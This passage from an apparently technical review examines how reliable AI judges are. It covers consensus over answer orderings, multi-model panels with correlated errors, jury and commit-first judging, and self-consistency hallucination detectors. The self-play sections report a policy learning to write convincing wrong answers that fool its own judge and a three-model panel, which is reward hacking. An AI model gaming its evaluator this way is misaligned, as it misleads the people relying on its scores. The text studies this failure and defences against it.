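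On 100 pairs for each judge, average accuracy across subject areas rose from 76.21% to 78.91% for GPT-5.4 and from 79.09% to 82.33% for Claude. Huang and colleagues report no significance test for these gains, which amount to about three pairs in a hundred. The separate call could also account for the improvement, because the judge works out its own answer as well as seeing the same pair again.

### Why so many errors survived

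Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of consensus with a simple model. Suppose a judge picks the best answer in each order with probability q, where q is more than one half, and its errors in different orders are independent. For an odd number of orders K, the chance that a majority vote is wrong is at most

exp(−2K(q − ½)²).

With q = 0.86 and seven orders, this limit is 16%, which is higher than the 14% error rate of a single reading and so is no help here. The exact probability that at least four of the seven votes are right is much more favourable:

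Σ (7 choose k) × 0.86^k × 0.14^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7, ≈ 99.1%.

If the model were right, a judge would make about 3 errors on 300 questions. PCFJudge made 26 with GPT-5.4 (21 of the original 42 errors plus 5 new ones) and 31 with Claude (24 of the original 41 plus 7 new ones). Its formula uses more than a majority vote, but this cannot explain the gap, because using only the top votes gave similar accuracy in the single run.

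Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are unlikely to be independent, since every order involves the same judge, question and answers. The judge may find some questions easy in any order and get others wrong in any order. Suppose it is always right on 65% of questions, always wrong on 5%, and right in 70% of orders on the remaining 30%. A single reading is then right 86% of the time:

0.65 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.86.

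Seven votes together are right 87% of the time on the mixed questions, so overall accuracy rises to about 91%. More orders would bring it closer to 95% but never above it. These shares are invented, but they show how a judge could start at 86% and reach only 91%, as GPT-5.4 did.

Consensus can also make a judge worse on difficult questions. If the judge picks the accurate answer in only 30% of orders, that answer will win a majority of seven votes only 13% of the time. A single reading that happened to be right is then likely to be replaced by a wrong consensus, which may be how PCFJudge made some correct verdicts wrong.

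Some surviving errors may not be order-stable. The judge may have picked the accurate answer in two or three of the seven orders, too few to win the vote, and some apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. Huang and colleagues don't report how many answers the judge got wrong in all seven, which would directly measure order-stable error.

### Does consensus correct the reward for invented detail?

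The evidence that PCFJudge improves accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it reduces the reward for invented detail. In the corrected cases Huang and colleagues inspected, consensus replaced answers with unsupported detail with safer ones, including narrower answers that correctly stated that the evidence was limited.

These are only examples, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often the winning answer contained invented detail before and after consensus. The judge checked every answer for invented detail, so they could have compared how often the winners were flagged under each method. That comparison would still rely on the judge's flags, which miss any invented detail the judge mistakes for real, such as a made-up menu path.

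Consensus can help in cases like the worked example, where A's lead over B was 4 points in the first order, −7 in the second and −6 in the third, an average of −3. Suppose the judge would score B 6 points above A without the invented detail, but gives A 3 points for that detail. Position then adds 7 points to A's lead in the first order and subtracts 4 in the second and 3 in the third. These position effects cancel out in the average, so B wins by 3 points.

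If the judge instead gave A 10 points for the detail, A would lead by 4 points on average, however many orders were used. Averaging removes the effect of position but not the credit for invented detail, so the better answer can win only if that credit is smaller than the lead the judge would otherwise give it.

Answer B may often lack such an advantage when the judge doesn't know the program, and reordering the answers adds no information about the program. A different judge might know that the menu doesn't exist, and the program's documentation could show that nothing supports the path.

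### Choosing the orders

Researchers were combining verdicts from several orders before PCFJudge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* credits a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues with judging each pair twice, with the answers swapped. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, list later methods, including averaging scores over reversed orders and repeatedly sampling reshuffled presentations. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced permutation self-consistency, which combines a model's rankings of the same list presented in different orders. PCFJudge applies this idea to choosing the most factual answer.

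A larger study, *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026), supports the general approach. It tested five judges on 500 four-answer questions from RewardBench 2, in all 24 possible orders. Averaging over four carefully chosen orders raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.8% for Qwen3.8 27B, from 82.2% to 85.2% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 49.1% to 62.0% for the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Each judge's preferences came from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, so the gains may differ for judges that write out their reasons.

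The choice of orders also matters. A common approach is to rotate the list, giving ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each answer takes each position once, but A comes before B in three of the four orders. If a judge favours A when it precedes B, B when it precedes C, and C when it precedes A, rotation can't cancel these effects because the answers stay in the same circular sequence.

Yuan and Yuan recommend a *Williams square*, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each answer still takes each position once, but the set also contains the reverse of every order, so each answer precedes every other answer twice. The five judges were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate with this method than with rotation, using the same number of calls.

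With four answers, PCFJudge's seven orders can't put each answer in each position equally often, because seven is not a multiple of four. The method also reuses the same seven orders for every question, so some position bias may remain after averaging.

A poor choice of orders can also hide position bias. If a judge gives the same wrong verdict in every rotation of the list, the error will seem unrelated to order, although reversing the list might change the verdict. But a more stable judge isn't always more accurate. On questions where order affected Llama 3.1 8B, switching from rotation to a Williams square reduced disagreement between the averaged verdicts from 23.5% to 19.7%, but raised accuracy by only 0.06 points.

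Shuffling and averaging can also mislead developers who want to compare two models rather than choose one answer. Li and Ding had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection, but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding show that, under their statistical model of such judges, shuffling and averaging can reliably identify the best item if it is sufficiently better than the others. But when the same method compares two groups of items, it can produce a bias that more shuffles don't remove.

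The bias arises because acceptance rates don't rise in proportion to quality. Suppose an answer's quality equals its log-odds of acceptance. One model writes answers with qualities of 0 and 4, which the judge accepts 50% and 98% of the time. Another writes two answers of quality 2, which the judge accepts 88% of the time. Both models have an average quality of 2, but their average acceptance rates are 74% and 88%. PCFJudge avoids this problem when it picks the best answer to a single question.

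Each additional order requires another call, so predicting which verdicts will change could save money. Shaik and colleagues trained simple classifiers to make this prediction from a judge's internal activity during its first reading. The classifiers scored between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could then reorder only the pairs whose verdicts are most likely to change, although Shaik and colleagues did not measure the savings. The method also requires access to the judge's internal activity, which commercial providers rarely offer.

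### Training a judge to agree with itself

Training can also make a judge more consistent, without requiring extra calls each time someone uses it. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on their own repeated verdicts, without human labels. The judge compares the same two answers eight times, writing a critique and a verdict each time. The training program averages these verdicts, adds the average of the labels it gave the pair in earlier rounds, and uses the sum to decide which answer to treat as better.

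A verdict scores 1 if it matches this label and -1 if it contradicts it. If neither answer comes out ahead, every verdict scores 0. A matching verdict can score a further 0.1 if its critique closely resembles the others.

The training raised Qwen3 8B's average score on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, compared with 72.5% after similar training on human labels. Liang and colleagues also measured how often Qwen3 4B gave the right verdict in both orders. That rate, averaged over RewardBench and JudgeBench, rose from 59.9% to 65.2%, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels. The reward does not compare verdicts from different orders, so the judge became less sensitive to order without being directly trained to.

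This method can also reinforce a judge's tendency to favour invented detail. Suppose six of the eight verdicts favour an answer with an invented menu path, and the earlier labels favoured it too. The program rewards the six wrong verdicts and penalises the two right ones, which makes the judge more likely to prefer the invented path next time. The higher benchmark scores suggest that the judges' majority verdicts were right often enough to be useful overall, but Liang and colleagues did not test invented detail separately.

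## Panels of judges, and judges that answer first

One judge can read the same answers several times in different orders, but this won't give it knowledge it lacks. Developers can also have several different models judge each answer and combine their verdicts, for example by majority vote. If one judge prefers Answer A's invented menu path because of a quirk in its training, judges without that quirk can outvote it.

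The argument for such panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As with votes over several orders, the benefit depends on the judges making different errors. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Mistakes that several judges make on the same items are called *correlated errors*.

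### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics converts n votes with correlated errors into the number of independent votes that would average out error equally well. If one vote has variance v, the average of m independent votes has variance v/m. The average of n votes whose errors have an average correlation of r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. These are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

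and m is the panel's number of *effective votes*. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven developers, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

More judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel may still be a sensible choice for a developer who has no correct labels, since finding the best judge requires them.

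Unanimity was also a weaker sign of correctness than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Ambiguity in some of the sentences does not fully explain this, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and having the judges reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

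### Models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. On a larger leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

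Some of these shared errors are mistakes in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. But Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

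Newer judges make fewer errors, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
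| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had the fewest effective votes and the highest accuracy. The number of effective votes falls as judges repeat one another's errors, so a panel of poor judges can have many if their errors differ. The ten-judge panel also tied on 13% of pairs, and these ties counted as errors. For the three frontier judges, voting added only about one point to the average judge's accuracy.

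Larger panels have the same problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on tasks like Kohli's and found that together they provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. In small panels chosen from this pool, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different errors raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised decision model made 84 confident errors when applying scoring rubrics. The median verdict of three language-model judges was the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases.

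### Diversity or accuracy

Developers often choose judges from different companies in the hope that they will make different errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* why this may achieve little. If two judges have false-positive rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors on false claims have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

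p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each judge accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both judges accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving each judge's false-positive rate to 10% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

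They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each judge assesses a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two judges accept both claims, they must share an error. A similar test could expose judges that accept two different release dates for the same version of a program, but not judges that consistently accept the same invented date and reject the real one.

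### A jury that solves the problem itself

Panels do better in some settings. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark based on German law exams, cites earlier work in which three models marked exam scripts. Combining their marks raised agreement with expert examiners by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The models had the full grading context, which a reference-free judge lacks.

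The strongest results come from a panel that answers the questions itself instead of judging other models' answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3 235B write 12 candidate answers to each question. The jurors, three other models (DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5), each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. The method then selected the candidate whose final answer matched the most jurors' answers.

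Liu compared this jury with the most common answer among the 12 candidates and with a single model that scored each candidate from 0 to 10. The last column shows the accuracy of an *oracle*, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

| Benchmark | Most common answer | One model scoring | Jury | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
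| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

The jury was the best selector other than the oracle on all seven benchmarks. It also matched or beat four models trained specifically to check solutions, on the four benchmarks where Liu compared them. Some leads are small, and the 2.6-point lead over the most common answer on GPQA could be chance. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so the 20-point lead on AIME 2024 is a difference of six questions.

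Liu attributes the jury's success to jurors agreeing on right answers but making different mistakes. The correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from the same models to separate this effect from the jurors' ability. The mixed panels did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but between 0.8 points worse and 3.6 points better on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence for Liu's explanation is therefore strong only on AIME 2024, which is a small test.

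These findings are compatible with Kohli's. Kohli's judges had two or three labels to choose from, so they often gave the same wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer to a competition problem can be almost any number. Kohli also compared the panel with its best member, and Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest juror when the jurors differ greatly in ability.

### The accuracy law and the floor of shared errors

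Liu derives a law that predicts a jury's accuracy from its members' average accuracy (a), the correlation between their errors (r) and the number of jurors (M). The law also uses s, the chance that a juror's wrong answer is the one that other jurors also tend to give. Liu assumes that any other wrong answer comes from only one juror.

In the law, every juror has the same chance of getting a given question right, but this chance varies between questions, so several jurors tend to get the same hard questions wrong. The jury gets a question right if at least one juror gives the right answer and the shared wrong answer gets no more votes than the right one.

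Suppose four jurors are each right 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and s is 0.8. The law gives these probabilities:

| Jurors that are right | Share of questions | Chance that the jury is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 100% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 10% |
| 0 | 7.0% | 0% |

Overall, the jury is right about 87% of the time. If the jurors' errors were independent, it would be right 98% of the time. The 100% for two jurors comes from assuming that ties go to the right answer.

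Sometimes every juror gives the same wrong answer, and no check based on agreement can detect the error. Liu calls the frequency of such cases the *shared-error floor*. With k = 1/r − 1, it is

s^M × Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1.

The product is the chance that all M jurors are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the shared answer. In the example, k is 1 and the floor is

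0.8⁴ × (0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3 × 3.2/4) = 2.9%.

Four jurors with independent errors would all be wrong on only 0.16% of questions, even before counting whether their answers matched.

Liu extended the law to allow several shared wrong answers and compared its predictions with the results of a four-model jury. The predicted accuracy was off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and by about 10 points on AIME 2025. Liu calls the law "parameter-free" because nothing in it is fitted to the jury's results, but a developer still needs a few hundred questions with known answers to measure a, r and s.

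The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

Liu examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models were marked wrong for the same answer. In two, the models were right and the grading program had failed to recognise their answer. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram. In a clearer case of shared error, all four models linked an absorption line in astronomy to the usual source of such lines. Models could likewise agree on an invented menu path, because many programs do put sync settings under "Advanced".

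### Self-play against a judge

Unlike Liu's jurors, most judges read the candidate answers, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Zhou showed this happening in *self-play*, in which a model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts.

The main experiment used Qwen3 4B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process once. Zhou used a hidden answer key only to measure accuracy, and kept the model from reasoning at length when it wrote answers so that it would make many mistakes.

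On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The policy had learned to write more convincing wrong answers, which were shorter on average and neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so rewarding the judge's verdicts caused the inflated pass rate.

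With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the result occurred in only three of five training runs.

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers the judge accepts and how many right answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate is

accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate,

where the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. Subtracting accuracy leaves

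gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate.

In one of the Qwen runs, the judge ended up accepting 90.6% of wrong answers and rejecting about 3.5% of right ones. With accuracy at 0.20, the gap is

0.80 × 0.906 − 0.20 × 0.035 = 0.72,

close to the average of 0.735 over three runs.

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because the judge can't wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong. This bound follows from the definitions, so no experiment could contradict it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiments do show that training can bring the gap close to the bound. When the policy could reason at length, it was right 84% of the time on a related test, and the gap was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, where the policy was right 89% of the time, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy.

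### A panel accepts the same wrong answers

Zhou then gave the trained policy's answers to judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and accepted an answer only if all three judges did. This panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, up from 44% before self-play. The average over three runs was 65%.

The panel's 55% is barely below the 57% that the Llama judge accepted alone. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. The panel also rejected more than a third of the right answers, so it had become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

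Zhou also trained the policy with the strict panel's verdicts as the reward, which made the problem worse. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73% while accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen judge that played no part in training also accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

To explain this, Zhou assumes that all the judges respond to a shared cue, how plausible an answer looks. The more plausible a wrong answer looks, the more likely each judge is to accept it. Suppose each of three judges accepts a clumsy wrong answer 50% of the time and a convincing one 95% of the time, with no other connection between their verdicts.

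| Rule | Clumsy wrong answer accepted | Convincing wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least two judges accept | 50% | 99% |
| All three accept | 12.5% | 86% |

The strict rule accepts fewer wrong answers, but a policy can defeat both rules by becoming more convincing. It can also defeat any other *monotone* rule, one where an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. Weighted votes are monotone if no weight is negative. As an answer becomes more plausible, each judge becomes more likely to accept it, so the panel can't become less likely to accept it. If every judge is almost certain to accept an answer, the panel is too.

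A rule could instead treat unanimous approval as suspicious, but it would then reject good answers that every judge rightly accepts.

The argument holds only if every judge relies on plausibility. If one judge can detect that the menu path doesn't exist, it will keep rejecting Answer A however convincing the wording becomes, and a rule that requires unanimity will reject A too. A strict panel can therefore work if at least one judge has the right information for each question. Zhou tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and a panel of frontier models might have that information more often.

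### Making the judge answer first

Asking a judge to check more carefully may not be enough. Zhou told the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself and reject any answer it was uncertain about, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In *commit-first judging*, the judge must write down its own answer before using the answer under review, and it accepts only if the two match. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the answer under review throughout.

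The policy got about 90 of the test's 128 questions wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. In a larger test on all 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

The method works because an independent judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems correctly, so the limit was 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% of wrong answers far exceeded it, which suggests that the visible answer had influenced its supposedly independent solution.

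Some of the improvement may have come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

The method also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. Zhou repeated the Qwen self-play with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

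Liu found that rewards based on independent solutions can also improve a model. Liu fine-tuned a small Qwen model on those of its own answers that matched the consensus of three other models. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when Liu used the correct answers instead. These were single training runs, and the model had less opportunity to exploit the reward than in Zhou's repeated self-play. Still, the contrast with Zhou's panel suggests that whether the models answer independently matters more than how many there are.

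### When the judge can't solve the problem

The reliability of a judge that answers first depends on how good its own answers are. Zhou tested this with best-of-N selection on 120 programming problems, measuring how far the judge's pass rate for the programs it selected exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 candidates per problem, answering first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

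The remaining gap for the larger judge may also exist because programs are hard to compare. Two correct programs can look completely different, whereas a school mathematics problem has a single number as its answer. Zhou's limit on false positives applies only when the judge accepts exact matches.

Kim and colleagues show the effect of errors shared by judge and policy. They used one model's answers as the answer key for others, which is effectively commit-first judging. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

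### From arithmetic to dates and sources

Zhou's formula for the gap applies to any question with a right answer. If a policy knows where a setting is for only 10% of obscure programs and always gives a path, a judge could overestimate its accuracy by up to 90 percentage points. Nobody has shown that training would bring the gap near that limit. The only factual benchmark in Zhou's study was TruthfulQA, where the policy already knew most of the answers.

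The argument about monotone rules also applies to a panel if every judge on it finds precise detail convincing. The experiments with added detail suggest that many judges do, but to very different degrees. Some of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested gave answers lower scores for citing a source. A panel that included such a judge might resist invented citations, but it could also reject real ones.

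Commit-first judging would probably work for a release date that the judge knows. If the judge doesn't know the date, its guess will rarely match an invented one such as 14 March 2023, so it will accept few false dates, but it will also reject true ones. Menu paths are harder, because there are fewer plausible guesses. Suppose the judge knows the right path for 20% of programs, and for the rest its guess matches the policy's invented path 30% of the time. It would then accept

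0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

of invented paths. Those figures are made up, and nobody has measured how often models guess the same menu.

If a judge first commits to a guessed path, Answer B's statement about the documentation won't match it. The judge would need the option to commit to "I don't know", and the developer would need to decide how to score a cautious answer in that case. Zhou's experiments did not include such answers.

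Judges can still share errors when they have a document to read. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) concerns models that extract loan conditions from companies' annual reports. If a threshold appears only in an attached exhibit and two systems both miss it, they agree but are both wrong. Judges that read the same incomplete manual could make the same kind of mistake about a setting.

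Longer answers contain many details and no single final answer to match. Zhou leaves this case to future work and suggests that judges could commit to a scoring rubric or a set of tests instead. Sources are especially hard to match because several pages may support the same claim. A judge that named one real support page in advance would reject an answer citing another real page, just as it would reject the invented "Managing sync". Someone has to check whether the cited page exists to tell the two answers apart.

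## Comparing a model's repeated answers

Checking whether a cited page exists takes a search, so developers often begin with a test that uses only the policy. They ask the policy the same question several times, split its answers into single statements, and score recurring statements higher. They assume that a fact the policy has learned will recur, while an invented detail will change. If the policy puts the sync setting under "Advanced" in one answer, "Account" in the next and "Display" in a third, it probably hasn't learned where the setting is.

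The answers differ because a language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word, so asking again would give the same answer and reveal nothing new.

### Why invented details rarely match

Precise details suit this test because two independent guesses seldom coincide. If a policy gives each of n options with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, two of its answers agree with probability

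p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ².

Suppose the policy has no information about when a program gained a feature, so it picks one of 20 years uniformly at random. Two answers then agree 5% of the time (20 × 0.05²). If it picks an exact day from those 20 years instead, two answers agree about once in 7,300 comparisons. A vague claim such as "some time in the last 20 years" could appear in every answer, whether or not the policy has any information about the program.

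The test is much weaker when the policy has a favourite guess. If it gives one year 60% of the time and the other 19 share the rest equally, two answers agree with probability

0.6² + 19 × (0.4/19)² ≈ 37%.

A policy that had learned the right year but often slipped would produce the same pattern, so a habitual fabrication looks like knowledge.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a simple filter based on agreement. It takes the policy's answer at temperature 0, samples k more at temperature 1, and returns the first answer only if at least half of the others support it. Otherwise it declines to answer. With ten samples, an invented year would pass about 6 times in 100,000 if the policy chose evenly among 20 possible years, but 83% of the time if each sample had a 60% chance of giving that year.

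### SelfCheckGPT

The method largely goes back to *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which checks a passage sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes a passage at temperature 0.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. A language model compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others, and decides whether the other passage supports it.
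4. The sentence's score is the share of the 20 passages that do not support it, so 1 means that none of them does.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found 73% at least partly inaccurate. The researchers measured how well the scores identified these sentences using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method catches most errors without flagging many accurate sentences. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for flagging at random.

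A harder test excluded the passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, and counted only the sentences with no truth in them. The score fell to 53.2, where chance would score 29.7. The method was therefore less reliable when true and invented sentences were mixed, as they are in most answers.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This made almost no difference on the easier test (93.6) but raised the score on the harder one to 65.3. In another variant, they ignored meaning and scored each sentence only by the word that was rarest in the samples. This crude method still scored 85.6 on the easier test, which fits the coincidence calculation, since other samples are unlikely to contain an invented name or year.

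### Semantic entropy

Two answers can agree in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. They sampled ten answers to a question and had a language model sort them into groups, putting two answers together if each implied the other. They then calculated the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups:

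semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version this is just the group's share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions. They scored each method by its AUROC, which is how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which counts different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.691, and a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true averaged 0.698.

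For longer texts, researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. A model wrote questions that each claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. These answers are easier to compare than whole biographies, because one version of a biography may describe a person's family and another their career.

Semantic entropy can mark a model as uncertain of a fact merely because the model's answers vary in precision. This happened when a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1 October 1998" in some answers and "1998" in others. The exact date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups.

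### Changing the context

Repeated answers to one prompt may agree because of the prompt's wording. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026), Wu, Jiang and Aragam tested whether answers stay the same when an irrelevant remark precedes the question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they told the model that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They took 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added remarks, then measured how far the distribution of answers had shifted. A small shift gives a high consistency score.

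Averaged over 16 models, this method worked better than plain repetition on SimpleQA. The typical gap between confidence and the models' actual accuracy was 0.166, compared with 0.393 for repetition. The AUROC rose only from 0.792 to 0.823, so the method mainly reduced overconfidence and only slightly improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. On long biographies, the AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.858 for repetition, but repetition did slightly better on a measure of picking out wrong claims.

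The score compares the two sets of answers with each other and does not require agreement within either set. In principle, a policy that guessed evenly among 20 years in both contexts would score well, because its distribution of guesses would be the same in both. With only 30 answers in each set, chance differences would lower its score somewhat.

Wu and colleagues found questions that the models usually got wrong but answered consistently in every context, with a noticeable cluster in high-school statistics. They suggest that these questions trigger misconceptions the models share. Changing the context can't expose these errors, because the wrong answers stay the same.

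### Fabrications that persist

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which the model's temperature-0 answer was wrong and all 15 further samples meant the same thing. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

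Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Some of this drop follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples never disagreed. A method that measures disagreement will rate those errors as more reliable than right answers that vary a little, so it can do worse than chance. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

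Rewording the question catches some errors that resampling misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in many wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. They called an error a "semantic illusion" if any version produced the right answer, and a "confabulation" if every version produced a confident wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues had used "confabulation" for almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

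With ten rewordings, 62% of the wrong answers were recoverable in this way and 36% were persistent. When one of the instructions invited the models to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell to 4%, and 32% moved into a separate category for expressed uncertainty. The instruction may have helped less than this drop suggests, because a single admission of uncertainty under any condition moved an error out of the persistent group. The models might still have given a confident wrong answer most of the time.

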